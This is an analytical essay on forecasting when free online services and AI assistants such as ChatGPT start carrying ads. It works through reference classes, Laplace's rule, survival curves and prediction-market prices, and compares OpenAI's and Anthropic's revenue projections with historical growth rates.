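The need for money explains part of the spread. Facebook's founders sold their first ads to help pay for servers. Twitter, Pinterest, Instagram and Snapchat had investors willing to pay for growth, and waited 37 to 50 months before carrying ads. Wikipedia and Signal belong to non-profit organisations that rely largely on donations and have no shareholders asking for advertising revenue.

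The product also matters. Search engines and video sites had obvious places for ads, next to the results or around the clip, and people were used to seeing them there. Messaging apps had no such place. Snapchat, Telegram and WhatsApp put their first ads in the more public parts of the app, outside private conversations. Snapchat's first ad appeared in the list of friends' recent updates, Telegram's in public channels, and WhatsApp's in the tab for status updates.

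ChatGPT resembles both search engines and messaging services. People ask it questions as they would a search engine, but they also tell it things they would tell a friend. It has no public area for ads, so OpenAI placed them below the answers in private conversations and kept them away from health, mental health and politics. Its 38-month wait was longer than Google's and much shorter than that of most messaging services. This fits the idea that ChatGPT is a mixture of the two, though one case can't confirm it.

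Founders' objections delayed some ads but seldom prevented them. In a 1998 paper, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, warned that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers. Google was selling ads within two years. WhatsApp's founders explained in a 2012 blog post why they didn't sell ads, and their successors began selling them 13 years later. Reed Hastings, then the head of Netflix, told investors in January 2020 that he did not want an advertising business, and the company had one by the end of 2022.

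A promise that a company keeps is rarely news, but Wikipedia's and Signal's records show that some last.

### How ChatGPT came to carry ads

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had disliked the idea of ads but never ruled it out. In May 2023, when ChatGPT was less than six months old, he told US legislators that he preferred subscriptions but might consider advertising, as B&T's *AI Has Put World In Danger, But We Might Take Ads* reported.

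Altman made his best-known remark about ads on 1 May 2024, at an event in Harvard's Memorial Church that Josephy and Ravi covered for the student newspaper in *‘That’s the Miracle’*. He said that he hated ads because they set a company's interests against its users', and that combining them with AI was "uniquely unsettling". SmarterX quotes him as calling ads "a last resort for us". According to Tubefilter's *OpenAI’s CEO said ads were a “last resort” business model* (2026), he preferred to have rich subscribers pay enough for everyone else to use ChatGPT for free.

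Tubefilter wrongly dates the talk to October 2024. eWeek's *OpenAI’s CFO Discusses Potential ChatGPT Ads While CEO Calls It ‘Last Resort’* (2024) described it as recent in December and changed its location to the business school. OpenAI announced ads 20 months after the remark, not the 15 that Tubefilter's date implies. Anyone who compiles a timeline from news reports will find errors of this size, which can matter when several of the gaps in a table are only a few months.

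By December 2024, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, was openly discussing ads as a possibility. Altman's view had softened by 2025. In later comments reported by Search Engine Land, he praised Instagram's ads for showing him things he was glad to buy and said there was probably "some cool ad product" that would benefit users, though he didn't yet know what it would be.

OpenAI then delayed its advertising plan. PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay* reports that on 2 December 2025 the company issued a "code red" directive that put its resources into improving ChatGPT. OpenAI announced the ad test on 16 January 2026 and began it in February.

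OpenAI presented ads as a way to widen access. In its announcement, it promised that people could use ChatGPT more, with fewer limits or without paying, and described its subscription and enterprise businesses as "already strong". Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026) quotes Friar telling an audience in Davos that the company's mission was for the benefit of humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay".

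Outsiders emphasised financial motives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to OpenAI's wish for more varied income for a possible stock-market flotation. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI’s New Business Model* (2026) cited leaked documents in which OpenAI projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Tangermann, in *Sam Altman Is Spiraling*, added that growth in paying subscribers had slowed in important markets.

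The two explanations are compatible, but money explains the timing better. OpenAI already wanted to offer free access in 2024, when Altman expected subscribers to pay for it. By 2026 it had far more free users to support, and subscribers were not covering the cost. Calling ads a "last resort" implied that they would come if other income fell short, so a forecaster in 2024 would have done better to estimate the likelihood of a shortfall than to treat the remark as a refusal.

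To limit the damage to users' trust, OpenAI labelled the ads, promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and said that advertisers would receive only totals such as views and clicks. People on the free plan could turn ads off if they accepted fewer messages a day. According to Tubefilter, OpenAI asked advertisers for $60 per thousand views, about three times Meta's average price.

Futurism reports that Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned and warned in a New York Times essay that the company might use ads to manipulate users in ways nobody yet understands. In late March, OpenAI said that the test had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that users dismissed few of the ads. This is weak evidence about trust in the longer run, because OpenAI chose the measures and didn't publish the figures. But it probably does show that users weren't leaving in large numbers,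 and the risk that they would was the main commercial argument against ads.

### Other AI assistants

AI products are a small class of their own, with the same definitions as before.

| Product | Launch | First paid ads | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's Bing Chat, now Copilot | Feb 2023 | Mar 2023 | 2 |
| Google's AI Overviews | May 2024 | Oct 2024 | 5 |
| Perplexity | Dec 2022 | Nov 2024, later withdrawn | 23 |
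| ChatGPT | Nov 2022 | Feb 2026 | 38 |
| Claude | Jul 2023 | None | 41+ |
| Gemini app (launched as Bard) | Mar 2023 | None | 44+ |

Microsoft and Google added ads soonest to the AI answers in their search engines. Google had a strong reason to hurry with AI Overviews, because the summaries take up space on a page that already earned money from ads. The Gemini app doesn't replace an existing page of ads, so Google gave up less by keeping it ad-free. Google therefore has both one of the shortest waits in the table and the longest. Meta has taken a middle approach since December 2025, using people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose the ads they see on Facebook and Instagram. The table doesn't include this because it covers only ads inside assistants.

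Perplexity, an AI search company, is the only company in either table that has withdrawn its ads. TechRound recounts that in 2024 Perplexity argued that subscriptions alone would not pay for its plan to share revenue with publishers. EMARKETER reports that the executive Perplexity hired to run advertising left within nine months, and that the company stopped accepting new advertisers in October 2025. The Decoder's *Perplexity pulls advertising from its search engine* explains that the company now calls itself an "accuracy business", because ads made users doubt every answer, and relies on subscriptions costing $20 to $200 a month.

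Trust may not have been the only reason Perplexity stopped testing ads. According to EMARKETER, the company was struggling to make money from AI search, and giving up a small, disappointing ad business is easier than giving up a large one. EMARKETER also cites an Ipsos survey in which 63 per cent of US adults said that ads in AI search results made them trust the results less. OpenAI faced the same public opinion but continued to expand its ads. According to Search Engine Land's *Perplexity stops testing advertising*, Perplexity may return to advertising or may "never ever need to do ads".

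The timeline lists Perplexity as adopting ads after 23 months, although it has none today. All 11 older services that adopted ads still carry them, though survivorship bias may explain part of this.

Anthropic has made the clearest promise to avoid ads. It published *Claude is a space to think* in February 2026, around the time it ran advertisements mocking ads in chatbots, which OpenAI's Sam Altman called funny but unfair. Anthropic argues that people tell an assistant more than they would tell a search engine, often about sensitive matters. If a user mentions trouble sleeping, an assistant that depends on ads has a reason to look for something to sell as well as for the cause. Anthropic also argues that even ads shown separately from the answers would reward the company for keeping people in the app longer.

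Anthropic also argues that advertising tends to expand once a company depends on the revenue. Instagram and Pinterest support this, since both went from a few chosen brands to open ad sales within two years, and ChatGPT's ads spread even faster. Anthropic's income from businesses and subscribers makes its promise easier to keep. However, it allowed for a change by saying it would be open about its reasons if it needed to revisit the decision. The promise is firmer than "last resort", but it is a statement of current policy and does not bind the company in 2030.

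Google may be the next company to add ads. *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* (Dosi, 5 December 2026) reported that Google was preparing ads for Gemini, with systems that would search conversations for commercial opportunities. The evidence came from an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and included a Google DeepMind job advertisement. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian) describes the aim as making up for slower growth in Google's existing ad business. The audience is large enough, since *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo) reported in October that the app had passed a billion monthly users.

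Google has set no launch date for ads in Gemini, so Gemini remains a censored case at 44 months. A job posting is good evidence that a company is working on ads, but WhatsApp users first saw ads about seven years after Facebook announced its plan to show them.

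## How much can a dozen past cases tell you?

The list of earlier free services has 15 cases, and the groups most like ChatGPT have between one and six. That is too few for a precise forecast, but simple formulas can show how uncertain the forecast should be.

### Counting yeses and noes

Eight of the 15 are search, video or social services that are still running, and all eight carry ads. The base rate is therefore 100 per cent. A forecaster who took that literally would be certain that the next such service will sell ads, and eight cases don't justify certainty. In the eighteenth century the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a correction, now called the rule of succession:

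estimate = (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Here *n* is the number of cases and *k* is the number in which the event happened. Eight out of eight gives 9/10, or 90 per cent.

The rule follows from an assumption about *p*, the unknown long-run rate. Before looking at any cases, Laplace treated every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing *k* yeses and *n* − *k* noes is proportional to

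*p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

We reweight each value of *p* by how likely it makes the observed cases. The result is a curve called the beta distribution, with parameters *k* + 1 and *n* − *k* + 1 and an average of (*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

The curve also gives a range for *p*. With eight yeses out of eight, the chance that *p* is below *x* is *x*⁹. Setting *x*⁹ to 0.05 gives *x* ≈ 0.72, so there is a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is below 72 per cent.

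Laplace's starting assumption works like adding two imaginary cases, one yes and one no. Other starting assumptions, which statisticians call priors, add different numbers of yes and no cases. The table shows the estimates that four reasonable priors give when eight out of eight real cases are yes.

| Imaginary cases added | Estimate (%) | 5 per cent lower bound (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half a yes and half a no | 94 | 79 |
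| 1 yes and 1 no (Laplace) | 90 | 72 |
| 2 yeses and 2 noes | 83 | 64 |
| 1 yes and 3 noes | 75 | 53 |

The last prior suits someone who thinks that about one service in four sells ads. The estimates run from 75 to 94 per cent, so the choice of prior matters a good deal with eight cases. With 80 out of 80, the same four priors would give estimates of 96 to 99 per cent.

Laplace applied his rule to the sunrise. If the sun had risen every day for 5,000 years and you knew nothing else, the odds that it would rise tomorrow would be about 1.8 million to one. He added that someone who understood why the sun rises would put the odds far higher. The rule assumes that the forecaster knows only the count of past outcomes, but forecasters usually know more than that about a company in the news every day.

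### Services missing from the count

The eight-out-of-eight class contains only services that are still running, which is a worse problem than its prior. It leaves out two failures, Vine and Google+. Adding them makes eight out of ten, for which Laplace's rule gives 75 per cent, with a lower bound of 53 per cent. Including the two failures lowers the estimate by 15 percentage points, as much as the most sceptical prior in the table did.

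The more failures the list omits, the more it inflates the estimate. If it had omitted five services that closed without ads, the corrected estimate would be 9/15, or 60 per cent, and if it had omitted ten, 45 per cent. The beta distribution does not correct for this survivorship bias, because its lower bound of 72 per cent accounts only for chance variation in a representative sample, and a list of survivors is unrepresentative.

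A proportion also leaves out timing. Facebook and Pinterest both count as a yes, although Pinterest took four years longer. Forecasting a question with a deadline requires a method that uses how long each case took.

### The survival curve

Medical researchers often want to know how long patients live after a treatment, when some patients are still alive at the end of the study. Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published the standard solution in 1958. It estimates *S*(*t*), the share of cases in which the event has not yet happened after time *t*:

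*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *d*/*n*) over every event time up to *t*

For advertising, an event time is a month in which at least one service showed its first paid ads, and *d* is the number of services that did so. The number "at risk", *n*, counts the services that had reached that age without ads and that the forecaster could still observe. A service that closes counts in *n* until it closes, and one that is younger than *t* on the day of the forecast counts until that day.

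The next table shows the curve as a forecaster could have drawn it on 1 January 2025, when WhatsApp and Threads did not yet have ads. Threads was then 18 months old.

| Month | At risk (*n*) | First ads (*d*) | 1 − *d*/*n* | *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.93 |
| 15 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 13 | 1 | 12/13 | 0.80 |
| 17 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 0.73 |
| 37 | 10 | 2 | 8/10 | 0.59 |
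| 45 | 8 | 1 | 7/8 | 0.51 |
| 50 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.43 |
| 98 | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 0.32 |

The number at risk falls from 12 to 10 between months 17 and 37 because Google Search got ads and Threads had not yet been available long enough to count. Vine leaves the at-risk group after 48 months and Google+ after 93.

Dropping the six censored services makes a forecast too early. Long waits are more likely than short ones to be unfinished, so the dropped cases are mostly slow ones. The nine services that already had ads had waited a median of 37 months, but the full curve, which includes the censored services, doesn't fall below one half until month 50. Treating a censored case as a service that will never have ads is the opposite mistake. Threads would have counted as one of these, and it began testing ads that same month.

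The method also assumes that services that closed would otherwise have adopted ads at the same rate as the rest. That is doubtful, since a service may close because it can't find a way to make money. The assumption also makes no sense for a question about ads by a certain date, because a closed service will never have them. For the ten services without ads at 25 months, the curve gives a 56 per cent chance of ads by month 98. Five of the ten had them by then, and the difference comes from Vine and Google+, which closed without ads.

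### The forecast for 2025

On 1 January 2025 ChatGPT was 25 months old and had no ads. It would be 37 months old at the end of the year. Services that adopted ads before month 25 are no longer relevant, so the forecaster divides them out:

chance of ads in 2025 = 1 − *S*(37)/*S*(25) = 1 − 0.587/0.733 = 20 per cent

No service drops out between months 25 and 37, so the observed rate is two (Instagram and Snapchat) out of the ten services at risk, and Laplace's rule and the beta distribution apply directly. The table gives the result for three versions of the class, each with a range that has a 90 per cent chance of containing the true rate if the assumptions hold.

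| Class | At risk at month 25 | Ads by month 37 | Survival curve (%) | Laplace's rule (%) | 90 per cent range (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 services | 10 | 2 | 20 | 25 | 8 to 47 |
| Without Wikipedia and Signal | 8 | 2 | 25 | 30 | 10 to 55 |
| Independent start-ups with outside investors at month 25 | 4 | 1 | 25 | 33 | 8 to 66 |

The second class leaves out non-profits, which is debatable because a non-profit controlled OpenAI at the time. The third contains Twitter, Pinterest, Snapchat and WhatsApp. Its features resemble OpenAI's most closely, but its range is so wide that it rules out very little.

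The three estimates are close, but that is partly luck. Instagram and Snapchat both got their first ads in month 37, the last month of the window. If the question had closed one month earlier, the survival curve would have given zero for every class. A forecaster can check the original figure by averaging over a longer period. Between months 25 and 50, the ten services spent 217 months in total without ads, and four of them adopted ads. That is a rate of 1.84 per cent a month, or 20 per cent over 12 months, which supports the original figure.

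Narrower classes contain no usable cases. Google Search is the only search engine on the list, and it had ads by month 17, so the list has no search engine that still had no ads at month 25. Other AI assistants don't help either, because they were all newer than ChatGPT.

Removing all the censored services would have given a forecast of two out of five, or 40 per cent. That is twice as high as it should be, and nothing in the calculation would have revealed the error. Survivorship bias distorts this forecast less than it did the proportions. A forgotten service that closed after a year doesn't affect the answer, because it would have left the list before month 25. Only forgotten services that were still running without ads at month 25 matter. Five that ran past month 37 without ads would lower the chance from 20 to 13 per cent.

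### What the prediction markets expected

Polymarket, a site where people bet real money on future events, ran a question on whether OpenAI would put ads in ChatGPT by 31 December 2025. A share in Yes paid a dollar if it happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of 20 cents implied a chance of about 20 per cent. Under the rules, a release limited to one region, model or group of users counted if OpenAI had publicly announced it. Closed tests and announcements without a release didn't count.

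According to Struct, a site that tracks Polymarket trades, 1,419 traders exchanged $685,000 on the question. The last trades it lists were mostly at 0.1 cents for Yes, which implies a one-in-a-thousand chance. The question closed as No. About six weeks after the deadline, OpenAI began its American test, which would have counted under the rules if it had started in time.

It isn't fair to compare the 20 per cent forecast with a closing price, because the traders had a year of news that a forecaster in January 2025 lacked. For example, MarTech's *ChatGPT with ads* described internal documents during 2025 in which OpenAI appeared to expect $1 billion from "free user monetization" in 2026, which pointed to ads after the deadline. Earlier opinions varied more on Manifold, a forecasting site that uses play money. Before the 2025 deadline, the question *Will we see Ads in an OpenAI product served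 by Reddit*, which had almost no trading, stood at 31 per cent. Its page also listed two related questions. Whether a chatbot from any of four big AI companies would show ads in its responses in 2025 was at 38 per cent, and whether people would be able to buy ads in a mainstream AI assistant before 2026 was at 12 per cent. These events are so similar that the gap probably came from the wording and thin trading.

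Accrue's *GPT ads by...?* shows that Polymarket offered the same question with three deadlines, which attracted $1.2 million in all. Struct records that the January question, which had only 110 traders, closed with Yes at less than a cent, and that the March question resolved Yes. Dalal (2026), in *OpenAI Ads Possible In Q1, Polymarket Says*, reported that on 15 January, one day before OpenAI announced its test, traders gave ads a 37 per cent chance of arriving by the March deadline.

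A forecaster using the class on the same day would have done much worse than the market. ChatGPT was then 37 months old, and none of the eight services still at risk had adopted ads between months 37 and 40, so the survival curve gives a probability of zero and Laplace's rule gives 10 per cent. The market had a Brier score of 0.40, compared with 0.81 for Laplace's rule and 1 for the curve. Traders could read reports that OpenAI had an advertising plan and had only delayed it. Few of the eight services are likely to have had such a plan at the same age, so they were no longer a good match for ChatGPT.

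### What one outcome can show

ChatGPT had no ads at the end of 2025, so on the Polymarket question the full class's forecast of 20 per cent has a Brier score of 0.04, and the forecast of 40 per cent from the class without censored cases has a score of 0.16. With a deadline at the end of February 2026, the scores would have been 0.64 and 0.36, and the worse class, the one without censored cases, would have scored better. The ranking depends on a few weeks in one company's schedule, so it can't show which method is better.

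The outcome should change a forecaster's mind only slightly. Suppose a forecaster thinks the 20 and 40 per cent classes are equally likely to be right. The outcome was No, which had a probability of 0.8 under the first class and 0.6 under the second. By Bayes' theorem, the forecaster should now give the first class a probability of 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or 57 per cent. If the first class is right, it would take about 33 independent questions of this kind to reach odds of 20 to 1 in its favour, and nobody has that many about when AI assistants adopt ads.

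The reason to keep censored services in the sample is that leaving out unfinished waits makes the typical wait look too short. That reason would have been just as strong if OpenAI had launched ads in November 2025.

### Cases that share an owner

The formulas so far assume that each service is a separate piece of evidence. Meta owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and Google owns Google Search and YouTube, so the eight services behind the 90 per cent figure have only five owners. When Meta put ads in Threads, it was partly repeating a decision it had already made for Instagram.

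A standard correction replaces the number of cases with a smaller effective number:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between cases with the same owner, from 0 for unrelated decisions to 1 for identical ones, and *m* is the number of cases each service's owner has, averaged over the services. Meta owns three of the eight services, Google owns two, and the other three have separate owners, so *m* is (3×3 + 2×2 + 3×1)/8 = 2. If ρ is 0.5, which is only a guess, the eight services count as about 5.3 independent ones. Laplace's estimate falls only from 90 to 86 per cent, but the lower bound falls from 72 to 62 per cent. Owners don't always make the same decision, as YouTube and Google+ show.

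Services with different owners also copy each other. Sheryl Sandberg ran a large part of Google's ad sales before Facebook hired her in 2008 to build up its own. And companies respond to the same market at the same time. Instagram, Pinterest and Snapchat all showed their first ads between November 2013 and October 2014, as advertisers were moving their budgets to mobile phones. The 20 per cent forecast for ChatGPT is based on two of these cases, Instagram and Snapchat, which may be closer to one observation about the shift to mobile advertising than to two about free services.

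Dependence between cases will be a bigger problem for anyone who builds a reference class of AI assistants. Goldman (2026) reported in *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* that Google had insisted it had no current plans for ads in Gemini two days before OpenAI announced its test. If Gemini gets ads in 2027, Google will have made that decision after watching ChatGPT's experiment for a year. Counting the two as independent successes would then overstate the evidence they provide about a third assistant.

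### When to let a small class only widen a forecast

A forecaster who also has an inside view can combine it with the class by treating it as a prior:

forecast = (*k* + *w* × *p*) / (*n* + *w*)

Here *p* is the inside estimate and *w* is the number of past cases it is worth. In Laplace's rule, *p* is one half and *w* is 2. In January 2025 a forecaster who took Sam Altman's dislike of ads seriously might have put the chance of ads that year at 5 per cent. If that estimate is worth ten cases, combining it with ten past cases that include two adopters gives (2 + 0.5)/20, or 12.5 per cent. If it is worth 40 cases, the forecast is 8 per cent.

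The class should move the forecast like this when little evidence supports the inside view and the cases mostly agree, even if the forecast is confident. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of ads in 2025 should have lowered that forecast a lot, because the top of the range for the full class is 47 per cent.

In other situations the class should change only how uncertain the forecast is. One sign is that a single case changes the answer. Without Instagram, the chance for 2025 falls from 20 to 11 per cent, and a one-month change in the deadline takes it to zero. Another sign is that the product being forecast has already passed a milestone that the others hadn't, as ChatGPT had by January 2026. Theising also warns that filling a class up to a fixed size can bring in less similar cases. With 15 services, every addition would raise that problem.

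Widening the range matters most for dates. Suppose that in January 2025 an analyst who followed OpenAI closely expected ads between October 2025 and June 2026. Among the ten services that had no ads at 25 months, the survival curve gives a 42 per cent chance of ads by month 50, which for ChatGPT was January 2027. The chance reaches 50 per cent only at month 98, in January 2031. The analyst should not have moved the best guess to 2031, because half of those ten services were non-profits, closed products or messaging apps with no obvious place for ads. But the analyst should have extended the late end of the range by several years and put perhaps a quarter of the probability on dates after 2027.

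Collecting more cases would help only if there were many. To estimate a rate of about 20 per cent to within 5 percentage points, with 90 per cent confidence, a forecaster would need roughly 170 independent services that had reached 25 months without ads.

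## What do past growth rates say about AI companies' revenue projections?

Forecasters of revenue have far more past cases to use than forecasters of advertising, because databases hold the sales of thousands of companies over many decades. In February 2026 Mauboussin and Callahan used one of these databases to judge OpenAI's projection of $145 billion in revenue for 2029, which requires growth of 108 per cent a year from 2024. They took every US public company that had yearly sales of $2 billion to $5 billion (in 2024 dollars) at some point since 1950, and measured how fast its sales grew over the next five years. The 18,897 growth rates they recorded averaged 7.0 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, and none reached 108 per cent.

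OpenAI had already raised its target by then. Battelle (2025), in *How On Earth Will OpenAI Hit $129 Billion in Four Years?!*, called an earlier projection of $129 billion in 2029 a fantasy. That projection required revenue to grow 103 per cent a year, and raising the target by $16 billion added only 5 percentage points to the required rate. Small differences in yearly growth compound into large differences in revenue over five years, so a forecaster should note which version of a projection they are using.

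### Nine and a half standard deviations

Mauboussin and Callahan describe OpenAI's projection as roughly a 9.5 standard deviation outcome. The arithmetic is right:

(108 − 7.0) / 10.6 ≈ 9.5

Growth rates don't follow a normal curve, as the two analysts point out in an endnote. More companies grow at close to the average rate than the curve predicts, and more grow at extreme rates. The curve therefore understates the chance of a result at least this far above the average, which it puts at about 1 in 10²¹.

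A normal curve suits quantities that are the sum of many small, independent influences, such as people's heights, but a single merger or hit product can dominate five years of a company's sales. About 0.1 per cent of companies in the data grew by 55 to 60 per cent a year, or about 19 of the 18,897 records, whereas a normal curve with the same average and standard deviation predicts 0.05 records.

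The table compares the normal curve with two fat-tailed curves that have the same average and standard deviation. The double exponential curve falls by a constant proportion with each extra point of growth. The Student's t curve falls even more slowly in its tails.

| Curve | Records expected at 55 to 60 per cent | Chance of 108 per cent or more |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.05 | 1 in 10²¹ |
| Double exponential | 8 | 1 in 1.4 million |
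| Student's t (3 degrees of freedom) | 10 | 1 in 4,100 |
| Actual data | about 19 | no cases |

These curves are only illustrations, and both still predict too few companies at 55 to 60 per cent. But the estimated probability depends heavily on the choice of curve. All three have the same average and standard deviation, yet the last makes OpenAI's projection more than 10¹⁷ times as likely as the first. At 9.5 standard deviations, the projection is far outside past experience, but a normal table would not give a reliable probability for it.

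### How many cases are there really?

The 18,897 records come from only 2,229 companies, an average of about 8.5 each. A company that stayed in the size range from 2010 to 2018 has nine records, one for each starting year. Its records for 2010–2015 and 2011–2016 share four of their five years, so the second adds little new evidence.

Keeping only records that don't overlap would leave roughly 4,000 to 5,500 of the 18,897. The formula for services that share an owner gives a similar result. If we guess that the correlation between records from the same company is 0.5, the full set is equivalent to at most about 4,000 independent records.

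Companies go through the same booms and recessions. The data cover about 15 separate five-year periods, and a technology as widely useful as computers or the internet arrived in only a few of them.

This matters little for the average, because even with 2,229 independent cases the standard error of the 7.0 per cent figure would be only about 0.2 points. It matters more when estimating the probability of an event that has never happened, because that estimate depends directly on the number of cases.

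### What to do with a count of zero

A forecaster who starts with a probability of zero can never raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability by the strength of the new evidence. Mauboussin and Callahan mention two common ways to get a starting probability above zero.

When none of *N* past cases succeeded, dividing 3 by *N* gives an upper limit on the success rate. If the true rate is *p* and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is (1 − *p*)^*N*, which equals 5 per cent when *p* ≈ 3/*N*. A higher rate would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of producing no successes. Laplace's rule, which with no successes becomes 1/(*N* + 2), gives a best estimate instead of a limit, so it is about a third as large.

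| What counts as one case | *N* | 3/*N* (%) | Laplace's rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each record | 18,897 | 0.016 | 0.005 |
| Records, allowing for overlap | 4,000 | 0.075 | 0.025 |
| Each company | 2,229 | 0.13 | 0.045 |
| Each five-year period | 15 | 20 | 6 |

Mauboussin and Callahan report that both methods give less than 0.1%. That is true of the full set of records, but counting companies instead raises the upper limit slightly above 0.1%. The last row is about whether any company of this size will grow that fast in a given five-year period. It is still relevant because OpenAI would be one of the likeliest companies to do so.

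Both methods use only the fact that no company reached the target, so they give the same estimate for growth of 108 per cent a year as for 1,000 per cent. A fat-tailed curve at least gives the higher growth rate a lower probability.

The larger problem is that all these calculations assume that OpenAI is a typical member of the class. A forecaster who has doubts about that can include them:

chance = (1 − *q*) × *a* + *q* × *b*

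Here *q* is the probability that the class is a bad guide to OpenAI, *a* is the estimate from the class, and *b* is the chance of success if the class is a bad guide. If *q* is 10 per cent and *b* is 20 per cent, the forecast chance of success is 2.00 per cent using Laplace's estimate from all 18,897 records and 2.04 per cent using the estimate from 2,229 companies. The eightfold difference in *N* changes the forecast by only 0.04 percentage points, whereas raising *q* to 20 per cent doubles it to about 4 per cent. Examining reasons to doubt the class is therefore a better use of the forecaster's time than refining the number of cases.

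### Starting again from 2025

Mauboussin and Callahan give two reasons to put OpenAI's chances above the base rate. First, ChatGPT reached 100 million users much faster than even TikTok, which took nine months, though they add that users don't necessarily bring sales because many don't pay. Second, OpenAI expected sales of about $13 billion in 2025, about 250 per cent more than in 2024.

They then repeated the exercise from 2025. OpenAI had projected revenue of $200 billion for 2030, which required growth of 72.7 per cent a year. Almost 3,700 records start with sales of $10 billion to $15 billion, and none shows growth that fast. Widening the class to all companies with sales of at least $6.5 billion gave more than 16,400 records, and none of those shows growth that fast either.

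The $6.5 billion limit is an unusual choice, so Mauboussin and Callahan probably lowered it until they reached a company that had grown that fast. If so, the count is zero partly because of where they stopped, and a forecaster should not give the exact limit much weight.

The database also leaves out private and foreign companies. ByteDance, the private Chinese company that owns TikTok, had revenue of about $7.4 billion in 2018 and $120 billion in 2023, according to press reports. That is growth of about 75 per cent a year, slightly more than OpenAI needs to reach its 2030 figure. ByteDance's accounts are not public, so the rate could be several points too high or too low. But if it is roughly right, at least one company of this size has grown about as fast as OpenAI projects, and private companies with popular consumer apps would be a better reference class for OpenAI than US public companies.

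Mauboussin and Callahan also compare Oracle's projection with past growth rates. Oracle expected revenue from its cloud division, which rents out computing power, to rise from $10 billion in its 2025 financial year to $166 billion in 2030, or 75 per cent a year. Companies that started with $8 billion to $12 billion grew by an average of 5.7 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of 9.6 percentage points. No company with sales of $5.6 billion or more had grown by 75 per cent a year.

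Oracle had signed contracts for much of the future revenue, which is a good reason to depart from the base rate. But its customers may be unable to pay, a risk Mauboussin and Callahan list along with financing and construction delays. OpenAI and Oracle are also partners in Stargate, a project to build up to $500 billion of AI infrastructure, so their projections are likely to both be met or both be missed. A forecaster therefore shouldn't treat them as independent tests of how well AI companies predict their revenue.

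### Inflation, technology companies and mergers

Morgan Stanley's *Bayes and Base Rates 2.0* (May 2026), a sequel by the same two analysts, answers several of the questions readers had about the February report. According to Latticework's investor newsletter, *The Monday Morning Briefing*, the new sample had about 19,300 records up to 2025, and OpenAI projected growth of 85 to 118 per cent a year.

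The February report sorts companies by size in 2024 dollars, but its growth rates include inflation, which averaged about 3.5 per cent a year in the United States from 1950 to 2024. Removing inflation lowers the class average from 7.0 to about 3.4 per cent. If future inflation is 2.5 per cent, the growth OpenAI needs also falls, from 108 to about 103 per cent. The gap is about 100 percentage points either way, so adjusting for inflation doesn't make the projection much more plausible.

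OpenAI could also be compared only with technology companies. According to Latticework, the information technology companies in the sample grew more slowly on average, but their growth varied more. OpenAI's projection was 7 standard deviations above their average, compared with 9 to 10 for all companies. Latticework concludes that the narrower class makes the projection look even less likely, but its figures imply the opposite. Under a normal curve, a result 7 standard deviations above average has a chance of about 1 in 780 billion, which is roughly a billion times the chance of a result 9.5 standard deviations above. Neither probability is believable, for the reasons already given, but an extreme result is less surprising in a class whose growth varies more.

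Latticework also calls the objection that AI is different an example of the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of thinking that two things together are more likely than one of them alone. There are fewer fast-growing AI companies than fast-growing companies overall. But the forecaster already knows that OpenAI is an AI company, and wants to know what proportion of AI companies grow fast. That proportion can easily be higher than it is for all companies.

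It is hard to find a label that groups similar companies. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1* (2026), part of its stock-market filing, lists the company's industry code as 7372, prepackaged software. A reference class based on that code would include makers of accounting programs that have no comparable computing bills. Theising found that selecting companies by industry code was worse than no selection for forecasts up to five years ahead.

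Morgan Stanley notes that there have been many disruptive innovations since 1950, so the reference class already includes companies that grew quickly because of them. That is a good reply to the claim that history has nothing like AI. However, Morgan Stanley also says that companies whose value lies mainly in assets like software and brands have shown they can grow fast. These companies are more common now than in 1950, so the older records may be a poor guide.

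Most of the companies with the highest sales growth in the records grew by buying other companies. Latticework reports that AOL came closest to OpenAI's projection, at 103 per cent a year, but only by absorbing a company more than five times its size. OpenAI's projection seems to rely mainly on selling more of its own products, so the comparable record is lower than AOL's. Anyone writing a forecasting question about OpenAI's 2029 revenue should specify whether revenue from companies it buys counts.

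According to Morgan Stanley's summary, past results don't show that OpenAI's projected growth is unachievable, but it is highly improbable given the historical record.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earned in 2026

Both companies grew very quickly in the first nine months of 2026. The table shows their annualized revenue. Anthropic's quarterly figures are its reported revenue times four, and the other figures are run rates from news reports.

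| Period | OpenAI ($ billion) | Anthropic ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | about 20 | 9 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | – | 46 |
| End of July | – | 65 |
| Mid-August | over 40 | – |
| Third quarter | – | 68 |
| September | almost 50 | – |
| End of November | 50 | – |

*OpenAI's Revenue Run Rate Tops $40 Billion as IPO Nears* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported the August figure for OpenAI. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026), an Epoch AI newsletter, gave the July figure for Anthropic and concluded that both companies were growing about as fast as any company of their size ever had, or faster.

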